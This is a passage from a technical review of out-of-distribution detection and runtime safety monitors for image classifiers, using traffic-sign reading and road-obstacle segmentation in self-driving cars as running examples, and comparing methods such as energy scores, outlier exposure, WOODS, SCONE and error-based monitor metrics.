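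A speed-limit sign so faded that it could read 30 or 50 comes from the same roads and camera as the training images, but a logit score flags it because the classifier's output is uncertain. The horse-crossing sign has the opposite problem, because it is outside the training distribution but may not be flagged. If the network recognises give-way signs by their red triangular border, a horse-crossing sign with a similar border may produce nearly the same features and a confident wrong answer. The horse distinguishes the two signs, but the network never had to detect horses to classify its training images.

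Li and colleagues reproduced this with a small network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence it had for real trucks. The failure is rather easy to produce with two or three classes, since a network with a thousand classes has to learn many more distinctions.

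### Misses on ImageNet

The problem persists with a thousand classes. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on textures, iNaturalist photographs and ImageNet-OOD, a test set Yang and colleagues built from new classes. When the threshold was set to keep 95% of ImageNet images, softmax confidence missed 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average, and energy, the largest logit and entropy each missed over 60%. Miss rates were about three in four on ImageNet-OOD and closer to one in two on textures.

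On the "striped" textures, every logit score performed close to chance. Some of the classifier's confidence on these images may have been justified, because the NINCO audit had found a zebra among them.

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, though many photographs show several objects. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find the ImageNet images with more than one valid label. The networks' predictions were appropriately less confident for these images, but the images are ordinary ID data. Logit scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%, whereas Yang and colleagues had measured about 80% for ImageNet images in general.

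They also tested BART, a language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96.3% of the time. At the threshold that kept 95% of ID pairs, it accepted at least 95% of the pairs in a collection based on image captions, no better than a random score. However, the same three labels apply to the caption pairs, so this is a covariate shift. If BART still judges those pairs correctly, accepting them is the right decision under OpenOOD's definition.

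### A detector that has seen the answers

To find out how well the features could separate ID from OOD inputs, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features and tested it on new ones. They call it an oracle because no deployed detector has examples of the exact inputs it will need to reject. Even with the largest network they tested, a vision transformer pretrained on 142 million images, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 95%.

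Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible error and argue that no detector using those features could remove it. That claim is too strong, because they tested only a linear boundary, and a curved one might separate images that a linear one can't.

The result can also be read as encouraging, because an AUROC of almost 95% means that the largest network's features contain most of the information needed to recognise the new classes. The best of six ordinary detectors still did clearly worse than the oracle, and the next experiment suggests why.

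Li and colleagues reduced the features of four ImageNet networks to between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the best result on a particular OOD test set. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by over ten points on average. But with one vision transformer, the directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made the score worse on textures and iNaturalist. For the sign reader, features that respond to a pictogram might expose a horse-crossing sign, while features that respond to lettering might expose an advertisement. A distance that counts every feature obscures both signals, and the engineers can't choose which features to keep without knowing what the car will encounter.

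Several common fixes have the same problem. Adding the Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence helped some networks on textures but gave no clear advantage elsewhere. Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about a network's weights. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though unknown objects remain just as unknown. In a test with three classes, detection got worse with more data. Li and colleagues also trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "unknown". The network put bottles and cans in the unknown class but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice.

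Estimating the density of the training data doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose ID inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0, and OOD inputs from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that matches the ID distribution perfectly flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 86%. A very inaccurate model, centred far below 0, assigns higher density to lower numbers and gets 92%. If the OOD inputs were centred on −2 instead, the inaccurate model would get 8%. The best detector therefore depends on where the OOD inputs are, which can't be determined from the ID data.

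### Outlier exposure and changed appearance

Outlier exposure does give the network examples of unknown inputs. Li and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, using the 597 ImageNet classes from OpenOOD as auxiliary outliers. They trained one network normally and one with outlier exposure, each for 100 epochs, gave the outlier term a weight of 0.5, and averaged three runs.

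Detection improved on most of the six sets of new classes, which included CIFAR-100, house numbers and scene photographs. It didn't improve on handwritten digits, probably because they look so different from the photographs used as outliers.

However, outlier exposure lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points when Li and colleagues tested it on images of known classes with a changed appearance. These images came from STL-10, CINIC-10, and a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell, though Hendrycks and colleagues had found almost no such loss with different outliers.

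Part of the loss may come from the choice of outliers. STL-10, CINIC-10 and the outlier set all contain pictures from ImageNet. The network may have learned to assign low confidence to anything that looks like an ImageNet picture, including a picture of a known class. This overlap can't explain a loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which come from the same source as the training data.

A more general explanation is that fog makes a stop sign look less like the training images, and outlier exposure teaches the network to spread its probability evenly across the classes for such inputs. With perfect training this would do no harm, because mixing in an equal probability for every class leaves "stop" the most likely. In a real network, "stop" keeps only a small lead, so a slight error can make another sign the most likely.

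A gate and a robust classifier can therefore need opposite kinds of features from the same network. To read signs in fog, the network should learn features that barely change when fog appears. Engineers encourage this by training on distorted images, and convolutional networks already have a similar insensitivity to position, responding to a sign in much the same way wherever it appears. But a gate that should warn of fog needs features that change with it. Even a gate meant only to detect new classes can suffer, because a network that learns to ignore faded or blurred details may also fail to respond to the horse.

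Li and colleagues suggest that engineers decide whether they want a system to cope with mild changes or flag them, and they think coping would serve many applications better. Engineers can avoid the loss of accuracy, though, by putting the detector in a separate network with its own weights, so that training it doesn't change the sign reader.

### When detection can be learned at all

The critique rests mostly on experiments, but there is a mathematical case for pessimism too. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm that sees only ID training data can learn to detect OOD inputs. (The Li here is Yixuan Li.) They suppose that an unknown share α of the test inputs is OOD, and define the risk of a detector as

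risk = (1 − α) × error on ID inputs + α × error on OOD inputs

where the ID error includes naming the wrong known class. The algorithm picks a detector from a fixed set, such as all the networks of a certain size. Detection is learnable if the algorithm's average risk approaches that of the best detector in the set as the training data grow. One rate of improvement has to hold for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration, and for every α.

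Detection becomes difficult when ID and OOD inputs overlap. Suppose half of the ID crops are clear signs, half of the OOD crops are clear advertisements, and the rest are too blurred to identify. If the detector doesn't have to tell signs apart, accepting blurred crops makes it wrong on half of the OOD inputs and none of the ID ones. Rejecting them does the reverse. Accepting is better when OOD inputs are rare and rejecting is better when they are common, but the training images are the same in both cases, so adding more of them won't help the algorithm choose.

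Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable whenever such an overlap is possible and the set of detectors includes some with essentially no error on ID inputs and others with essentially no error on OOD inputs. A detector that rejects everything meets the second requirement. So no algorithm can handle every possible pair of distributions unless the set of detectors is trivial.

Ruling out overlap isn't enough. Detection still isn't learnable for every non-overlapping pair under three assumptions:

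- For each input, the set contains at least one detector that rejects it.
- The set has limited capacity, in the sense of a finite VC dimension, which measures how many inputs the detectors can divide in every possible way.
- There is no upper limit on how many distinct inputs a detector in the set can accept.

Roughly, a detector with limited capacity can't draw an exact boundary around every possible collection of familiar images, so unknown inputs may fall in the gaps between the boundary and those images.

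Fang and colleagues show that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection with fully connected networks, or with softmax confidence or energy computed from them, is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The network must also be large enough, and mistaking one sign for another mustn't be penalised more than rejecting it. Digital images meet the finiteness condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of CIFAR's size. With one known class, the set of detectors would have to include nearly every way of dividing those images into familiar and unfamiliar, which makes the positive result about as far from practice as the negative ones.

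The most useful result is for far-OOD inputs. If OOD inputs are always at least a fixed distance from ID ones, the inputs are bounded, and the known classes are learnable, then a nearest-neighbour detector works given enough data. Near-OOD inputs may overlap with ID ones, and Fang and colleagues leave open when detecting them is feasible.

Later work has added both negative and positive results. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar impossibility theorems for AUROC and conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax the requirement for a single rate of improvement, and several of the negative results become positive. This helps engineers less than it seems, because the amount of data needed could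 then depend on a distribution that nobody knows in advance.

The theorems support Li and colleagues' conclusion better than their diagnosis. The theorems apply to any algorithm that trains only on ID data, even one that ignores class labels, so the limit comes from the lack of OOD data rather than the use of a classifier. They also don't show how large the errors will be on real roads.

### Learning from what the camera collects

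A deployed car can draw on more than ID data, because its camera collects unlabelled images all day and some of them show things outside the known classes. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) presents WOODS, a method that uses this mixture for training. WOODS minimises the share of unlabelled images that the detector accepts, while allowing it to reject only a small share of labelled ID images and keeping the classifier about as accurate as before.

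Suppose 10% of the unlabelled images are OOD and the detector has to accept 95% of ID images. The share it accepts is then

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × miss rate = 85.5% + 0.1 × miss rate

Only a lower miss rate can reduce this total without breaking the limit, so the method needs no labels for the unknown images.

On CIFAR-100, WOODS had an average miss rate 48 points lower than a strong baseline trained on ID data alone and 7 points lower than outlier exposure. A follow-up paper, *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024), repeats the standard setup and reports an average miss rate of 7.8% for WOODS. But in that setup, a detector tested on house numbers has already trained on an unlabelled mixture that contains house numbers. The test shows that WOODS can find more of what the camera has already collected, which is useful, but it provides little evidence about how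 WOODS handles a kind of object that appears for the first time. Even for its retest on plant diseases, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) builds the mixture by adding benchmark images to plant photographs.

Real unlabelled images would also include foggy stop signs. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, added these to the test. Half of their unlabelled mixture was CIFAR-10 images with noise, 10% was new classes, and the rest was ordinary CIFAR-10. They compared earlier methods with their own, SCONE. The accuracy columns come from the networks whose mixture contained house numbers:

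| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, noisy images | House numbers missed | Places365 scenes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier with energy | 94.8% | 75.1% | 35.6% | 40.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.7% | 37.6% | 0.8% | 27.0% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 90.2% | 20.7% | 0.9% | 23.9% |
| WOODS | 94.9% | 52.8% | 2.1% | 30.5% |
| SCONE | 94.7% | 84.7% | 10.9% | 37.6% |

Outlier exposure was about as accurate as the plain classifier on ordinary images, so an engineer who checked only those would not notice that its accuracy on noisy ones had halved. The comparison puts outlier exposure at a disadvantage, because it treats the whole mixture as outliers, including the ordinary images. WOODS was designed for mixtures, but not for mixtures with changed images of known classes. Its accuracy on noisy images was 76.4% when the mixture contained none of them, 65.6% when they made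 up 20% of it, and 52.8% when they made up 50%. This is good evidence that the loss of accuracy comes from pushing noisy images of known classes to the wrong side of the boundary.

WOODS rejects images whose energy is above zero. SCONE keeps that boundary but requires the energy of labelled ID images to be below a negative margin. This raises the logits of the correct classes, and should also raise them for a noisy image with similar features. Bai and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes and an idealised network. If the change in appearance shifts the difference between the two logits by at most 4, any margin below about −2.7 ensures that the network accepts the changed image and classifies it correctly.

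The size of the margin determines the trade-off between accuracy on noisy images and detection of new classes. With house numbers as the new class, moving the margin from 0 to −10 raised accuracy on noisy images from 52.8% to 84.7%, but also raised the miss rate from 2.1% to 10.9%. At −20, the miss rate was 19.0% and accuracy was no better. On scene photographs, SCONE missed 37.6%, hardly fewer than the plain classifier with energy. The test noise was also the same kind as in the mixture, so the results don't show that SCONE would work on fog after training on noise.

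### How much of the argument survives

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds to Li and colleagues and finds a similar gap. Across 19 settings with images, documents and other text, a linear classifier trained on examples of the unknown class had an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector trained on ID data alone closed the gap. However, one detector's AUROC of 32.6% on office memos was due to a mistake in the test, because its training documents included memos. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

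On the corrected memo test, the Mahalanobis score reached 93.7% and the classifier trained on memos reached 98.5%. Any detector should do worse than one trained on examples of what it has to detect, so a gap of this size does not prove that the Mahalanobis score measures the wrong thing.

The claim that outlier exposure leaves the basic problem untouched is also too broad. Li and colleagues argue that the network still has only known classes to choose from. But Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that ideal energy fine-tuning ranks inputs by how likely they are to be familiar images rather than outliers. This ranking answers the right question, but only for the outliers the engineers supplied. The remaining objection is that those outliers may not represent what the car will meet, and Li and colleagues themselves give autonomous driving as a case where the unknown objects differ each time.

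The scores do respond to new content, even if they weren't designed to measure it. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), the AUROC of most detectors rose by nearly 40% between the smallest and the largest semantic shift, although changes in appearance disrupted them. Li and colleagues concede that pretraining on many classes generally helps too. Among the 54 networks they compared, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K had a much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from ImageNet-21K. They attribute the increase to this overlap, whereas the NINCO team had found that overlap made little difference. Engineers building a sign reader could benefit from such overlap by pretraining it on road signs from every country.

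Their preference for coping with changed appearance rather than flagging it is justified only up to a point. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that such changes range from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible, and that a detector should reject inputs with artefacts of that kind. A classifier should still try to read a stop sign in light mist, but even a robust one can't read a sign completely covered in mud.

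## Catching unfamiliar inputs or catching errors

Misty and muddy stop signs both look unfamiliar, but the classifier can still recognize the misty one and not the muddy one. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it stops, and that OOD detection is only a proxy for catching these errors.

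"Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need" defines a network's scope as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct. Any other input is out-of-model-scope, and a perfect monitor would reject exactly those inputs. Whether an input is in scope depends on the network, so retraining a traffic-sign classifier, even on the same images, can change which inputs the monitor should reject.

Suppose a car crops out 1,000 signs, divided as follows (the counts are invented):

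| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 850, such as a clear stop sign read as "stop" | 50, such as a faded 30 limit read as "50 limit" |
| OOD | 40, such as a stop sign in light fog read as "stop" | 60, such as a horse-crossing sign read as "give way" |

A perfect OOD detector accepts every in-distribution input (the top row) and rejects every OOD input (the bottom row), so it accepts the misread speed limit and rejects the correct reading of the foggy stop sign. A perfect error monitor accepts only correct predictions (the left column). If the only OOD inputs were signs from new classes, the bottom-left cell would be empty, because the network has no correct answer to give for them, but the OOD detector would still accept the misread speed limit.

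### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues also object that nobody can say exactly where OOD begins. They brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-34, a standard convolutional network. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. Any of these steps could be the boundary. By contrast, a particular prediction is clearly either right or wrong, at least when the image has a reliable label.

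They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers as the familiar datasets. They paired each with nine OOD sets: three of new classes, three of changed appearance (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three of adversarial attacks. Using two networks for each pairing gave 54 scenarios.

A perfect OOD detector can be simulated by using the true ID and OOD labels as its verdicts. In tests, this simulated detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors on new classes, and a smaller share on inputs with changed appearance and on adversarial attacks.

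The 7% depends on the mix of test images. If half are familiar and half come from new classes, and the classifier is 93% accurate on the familiar ones, a perfect OOD detector catches 100 of every 107 errors, or about 93%. If only one input in 10,000 were OOD, the same detector would catch about one error in 700, because nearly all the errors would be on familiar inputs, which the detector accepts by design.

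Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. Four were softmax confidence and energy, each with and without ReAct, which clips unusually high activations before computing the score. The other two were the Mahalanobis score and Outside-the-Box, which records the range of feature values seen in training and rejects images whose features fall outside it. They used a statistical test on each pair of monitors to check whether one was consistently better across the 54 scenarios.

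The monitors ranked differently when they were scored on catching errors rather than OOD images. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not have the same lead in catching OOD images. The benefit of adding ReAct was also easier to see when the team counted errors. An engineer who chose a monitor from an OOD benchmark could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

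If a monitor is judged by the errors it catches, it makes little sense to fit it with misclassified images as examples of safe inputs. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Removing them before fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were correct stayed at 68%.

### Softmax confidence under the error yardstick

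The energy score was meant to replace softmax confidence, but the comparison looks different when errors on familiar images count. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that the usual OOD test rewards a detector for accepting familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. They instead measured the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds. They did not test energy, but they did test the largest logit, which is usually close to minus the energy. These are their results for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100:

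| Test images | Softmax confidence | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-100 | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 28.9% | 31.2% |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 31.2% | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-100 and house numbers | 53.3% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet | 32.1% | 27.0% |

Lower scores are better, and softmax confidence has the best score in every row except the last. Across all the datasets tested, none of the published alternatives beat the softmax baselines over the full range of failures. Methods from OOD research did best mainly on far-OOD new classes. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) similarly reports that none of nine confidence scores consistently beat softmax confidence on six medical datasets.

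*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test that includes energy. The test mixed familiar and unfamiliar images and counted every accepted OOD image as an error. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, the average error rate among accepted images was 24.1% for softmax confidence and 35.6% for energy with near-OOD images. With far-OOD images, the rates were 9.8% for softmax confidence and 21.4% for energy. On CIFAR-100 with a convolutional network, the two scores performed almost equally on near-OOD images, and energy did slightly better on far-OOD ones.

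Li, Sha and colleagues also combined two scores, accepting an image only if it passed both a threshold on an OOD score and one on softmax confidence. Adding an energy threshold lowered the error rate on CIFAR-100 with far-OOD images from 36.8% to 34.2%, but made almost no difference on ImageNet. The second score can't make these results worse, because the method picks the best pair of thresholds using the test images, which a deployed car could not do.

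### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

An error monitor still needs a measure of what its false alarms cost. The same four researchers proposed three measures in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). In the simplest case, where every error is equally harmful and the system treats each input separately, they are:

safety gain = wrong predictions rejected / all inputs
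residual hazard = wrong predictions accepted / all inputs
availability cost = correct predictions rejected / all inputs

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate, since the monitor either rejects or accepts each wrong prediction. Dividing safety gain by the error rate gives the share of errors the monitor catches. Dividing availability cost by the network's accuracy gives the share of correct predictions it rejects.

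In the example of 1,000 crops, the network is wrong on 110. Compare the perfect OOD detector with an imperfect monitor that rejects 40 of the 50 ID errors, 45 of the 60 OOD errors, 20 correct ID readings and 5 correct OOD readings:

| Monitor | OOD crops caught | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect OOD detector | 100% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Imperfect error monitor | 50% | 8.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

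An OOD benchmark would rank the second monitor far below the first, yet it stops more errors and discards fewer correct readings.

In real comparisons, one monitor is rarely better in every respect. Guerin and colleagues tested two monitors for a CIFAR-10 classifier on ordinary images and copies with altered lighting. One monitor used the classifier's own features, and the other used features from an autoencoder, a separate network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The autoencoder monitor had a safety gain of 18.4% and an availability cost of 30.4%, against 7.4% and 15.4% for the other. Per 100 images, it stopped 11 more errors but also rejected 15 more correct predictions. It is therefore the better choice if a missed error is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as a needless rejection, which is likely when recognizing stop signs and less likely when sorting a photo album.

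The general definitions allow some errors to count as more harmful than others. They give each outcome a safety score and a mission score, then compare the system's average scores with and without the monitor. Engineers can then penalize mistaking a stop sign for a 30 limit sign more heavily than confusing two similar speed limits. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same three measures to test a monitor for driving perception.

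A monitor that does well on individual frames can do poorly when the whole system is evaluated. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. The monitor checked image contrast and looked for detections that appeared implausibly between frames. Frame by frame, it did well, with a safety gain of 18.7%, a residual hazard of 6.0% and an availability cost of 6.5%. But over whole runs, it prevented only half of the accidents. It also cut availability, measured by driving time, by 80%, because any alarm, even a false one, stopped the car for the rest of the run.

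Rejecting an input can also be dangerous. In the same paper's test of emergency landing for drones, a monitor that rejected a safe landing zone could leave the drone without a good alternative, so the safety gain was sometimes negative. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) add in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that handing control to a human driver can be hazardous when the situation needs a fast reaction.

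### When nobody can label the errors

The main objection to Guérin and colleagues is that an error monitor needs information that engineers don't have for unforeseen inputs. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, call the definition of model scope "purely theoretical", because applying it everywhere would require knowing the correct answer for every possible input. Errors are easy to count on labelled datasets, as Guérin and colleagues answer, but those datasets contain only conditions that somebody thought to collect.

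When nobody foresaw an input, its unfamiliarity may be the only usable warning. Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) take this position in their paper on *Monitizer*, a software tool for tuning and comparing monitors. They hold that a network's answer to an OOD input is unreliable however confident it is. On this view, even a correct reading in fog the network was never tested in is partly luck, and the monitor should reject it.

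The way engineers argue for safety gives some support to treating the detection of unfamiliar inputs as a separate goal from catching errors. Engineers can measure the error rate on familiar inputs before a car is sold and design the rest of the system to tolerate it, for example by checking signs against a map. They can't do this for unfamiliar inputs. An OOD detector can flag inputs for which the measured error rate may not hold, so it can be useful even if it catches only a small share of all errors.

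Simple costs show when caution pays. Let p be the chance that a reading is wrong, and suppose that accepting a wrong reading costs C times as much as rejecting a correct one. Rejecting is better when

p × C > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + C)

With C = 10, the car should reject any reading with more than a 9% chance of being wrong. In the brightness test, the error rate was 6.3% on the original images and 19.6% on images brightened by a factor of 2. If no score could separate right answers from wrong ones, the best policy would be to accept all the originals and reject all the brightened images, which is what an OOD detector does. But that policy would needlessly reject many correct readings if a score could separate them. The dispute is therefore partly about how well confidence scores work under conditions nobody has tested.

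Energy scores may be unreliable for catching errors, because a disturbance that makes the network fail can also distort the features and logits that the monitor uses. In tests by Dario and colleagues on corrupted runway images, a monitor using the network's output layer generally caught fewer errors than one that compared simple image properties, such as brightness, with those of the training data.

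Dario and colleagues also propose a different way to classify monitors. They reserve the name "OOD monitor" for methods that examine the input without using the perception network. They class energy and softmax confidence as error monitors, because an alarm from either could mean that the image is unusual or that the network has made an error on an ordinary one.

The two positions are largely compatible. Engineers can use many kinds of unfamiliar input to provoke errors and still count errors as the final measure. Ferreira and colleagues recommend this because a monitor that catches errors well in one kind of condition may do badly in another. But a test cannot estimate the residual hazard from conditions it doesn't include.

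### Setting the threshold without the threat

Engineers also have to choose a threshold before they know what the car will meet. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) studied how much this matters in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*. They applied softmax confidence, energy, the Mahalanobis score and Outside-the-Box to two networks on each of three datasets, which gave 24 monitors. They tested each monitor against nine threats, one at a time, of the same kinds that Guérin and colleagues had used. The monitors had to reject wrong predictions, whether or not the image was OOD.

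For each of the 216 cases, they set the threshold using four different collections of images:

- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat the monitor would face
- familiar images and the eight other threats
- familiar images and all nine threats

Dang and colleagues then tested every threshold on new sets of familiar images and examples of the one threat. Thresholds from the second collection gave the best results, as expected. The monitors performed worse without examples of the threat, and they conclude that engineers can't expect comparable results in that case. This casts doubt on published figures whose thresholds or other settings were chosen using the same kind of OOD images as the test.

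More surprisingly, a broad mixture of other threats was no substitute for the right one. Once the collection included the eight other threats, adding the right one made no significant difference, probably because its images were too small a part of the mixture. For engineers who don't know the threat, the best option overall was to use only familiar images and choose the threshold with the highest g-mean. The g-mean is the square root of the product of two shares, errors caught and correct predictions accepted, so a monitor that rejects everything scores zero.

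Dang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Mahalanobis score on CIFAR-10 and an adversarial attack called FGSM. These are the results with thresholds chosen by g-mean:

| Images used to set the threshold | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | 90.9% | 31.9% |
| Familiar and FGSM | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Familiar and eight other threats | 61.3% | 15.7% |

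The monitor's AUROC is 84.8% in every row because the scores are the same and only the threshold changes. With the mixture, some correctly classified images had very suspicious scores. Accepting those predictions required a threshold so high that the monitor missed almost 39% of the errors. Dang and colleagues picked this example because it varied most among the monitors with a good AUROC, so the typical effect is smaller. Familiar images also worked unusually well here, probably because FGSM changes each image only slightly.

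The choice of metric to optimize also matters. Dang and colleagues tried F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of rejected predictions that are errors. Optimizing plain F1 led to rejecting every test image in 116 of 864 experiments. After they balanced the numbers of right and wrong predictions, F1 usually caught more errors than g-mean but rejected more correct predictions. The common threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions caught fewer errors than g-mean and, by construction, rejected fewer correct predictions.

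Li, Sha and colleagues found the same difficulty with two thresholds. They tuned a pair on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar images, then tested it with handwritten digits. The pair scored 26.0% on a version of F1 for accepting correct predictions, compared with 31.9% for the best pair for the digits.

Sometimes no threshold would help. In tests by Azeem and colleagues on a small network trained on handwritten digits, the energy score had an AUROC of 82% for Japanese characters but 21% for digits with inverted colours. It therefore ranked the inverted digit as more familiar than the ordinary one in about 79% of pairs. An engineer who tuned the threshold on Japanese characters would not see this problem.

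### How many alarms a camera would raise

A threshold that looks reasonable on a benchmark can be unusable on a camera that runs all day. Suppose the camera takes 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and one frame in 10,000 is OOD. If the gate rejects 5% of ID frames, it raises about 1,800 false alarms an hour, while only 3.6 frames an hour are OOD.

The share of alarms that are true is

q × (1 − m) / [q × (1 − m) + (1 − q) × r]

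where q is the share of frames that are OOD, m is the miss rate and r is the share of ID frames rejected. The table uses the CIFAR-10 miss rates for energy before and after fine-tuning, purely as an illustration, since neither comes from a road camera.

| Miss rate | OOD frames caught per hour | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2.4 | 1,800 | 0.13% |
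| 3.3% | 3.5 | 1,800 | 0.19% |
| 0% | 3.6 | 1,800 | 0.20% |

Cutting the miss rate by a factor of ten barely changes the last column. Even if the detector missed nothing, about 499 of every 500 alarms would be false. For half of the alarms to be true at a 33% miss rate, the gate could reject only about one ID frame in 15,000, and such a lenient threshold would probably raise the miss rate.

The alarms look more useful if catching the network's errors also counts as a success. Suppose the network is wrong on 1% of ID frames, or 360 an hour, and the gate rejects half of those. About 180 of the 1,800 alarms counted as false would have stopped a wrong answer. Roughly one alarm in ten would then be useful, instead of one in 750, but the rest would still be a nuisance.

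A common way to reduce false alarms is to wait until the detector flags several frames in a row. If each ID frame had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, three flagged frames in a row would be rare. But neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so a patch of glare or a dirty lens can trigger the detector on many frames in a row. The table compares independent frames with a case where a flagged frame has an 80% chance of being followed by another. In both cases the detector flags 1,800 frames an hour, and each unbroken run of flagged frames counts as one alarm.

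| Flagged frames required | False alarms per hour, independent frames | False alarms per hour, linked frames | Delay added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,710 | 360 | none |
| 2 | 86 | 288 | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 4 | 230 | 0.2 seconds |
| 5 | 0.01 | 147 | 0.4 seconds |

Requiring five flagged frames in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every four days of continuous driving if frames were independent, but there would still be more than two a minute if frames were linked. The false-alarm rate for single frames therefore isn't enough to calculate how long runs of false alarms last, so engineers need to measure this on recorded drives.

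A car at 108 km/h travels 12 metres during the 0.4-second delay. Waiting also makes brief sightings easier to miss. Suppose an unknown sign is visible in only three frames and the detector misses each one independently 33% of the time. It would flag at least one frame in 96% of cases, but all three in only 30%. In practice, a sign that looks familiar to the network in one frame will probably look familiar in the next, so a longer sighting may not help.

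The car can avoid some of this trade-off by using different rules for different actions. It could immediately ignore the reading from any flagged frame, which does little harm if a clear frame follows, and slow down or hand over control only after a longer run of flagged frames.

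## Unknown objects on the road, pixel by pixel

The car's software sends the sign reader only the parts of the image that look like signs, so a mattress that has fallen off a lorry is never checked. To detect the mattress, the car needs an out-of-distribution score for every part of the camera image. Researchers usually start from semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel a class such as road, car or sky.

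The standard training set is Cityscapes, which has 2,975 training images of European streets, each 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, labelled with 19 classes. None of the classes fits a mattress, so the network assigns its pixels to the wrong ones. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a segmentation network confidently labelling a tiger as a person.

### An energy for every pixel

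A segmentation network produces 19 logits at each pixel, so the detector can compute an energy E for each pixel with the same formula as for a whole image. The result is an energy map the size of the image. Most methods then blur the map slightly so that a single odd pixel has little effect.

Softmax confidence drops at borders between classes, a problem it doesn't have with whole images. Along the line between road and pavement, two classes are about equally plausible, so the top probability falls towards 50%. *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift* (Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues, 2019) reports that a softmax detector raised false alarms along such borders and detected the edges of unknown objects but not their insides. Energy doesn't necessarily rise when two classes are tied. Two logits of 10 give an energy of about −10.7, which is lower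 than the −10 from a single logit of 10. In practice, the logits may also be smaller near a border, so using energy only helps to some extent.

### Pasting unknown objects into streets

Outlier exposure needs unknown pixels to train on. One early method, Meta-OoD, trained the network to make uncertain predictions on whole photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday pictures with each object outlined. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, object that an unknown thing on a real road is small and surrounded by ordinary street. A network trained on pictures that are entirely unknown has no examples of that arrangement.

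They cut objects out of COCO along their outlines and paste them into Cityscapes scenes instead. If m is 1 inside the outline and 0 elsewhere, each pixel of the new image is

(1 − m) × street pixel + m × object pixel

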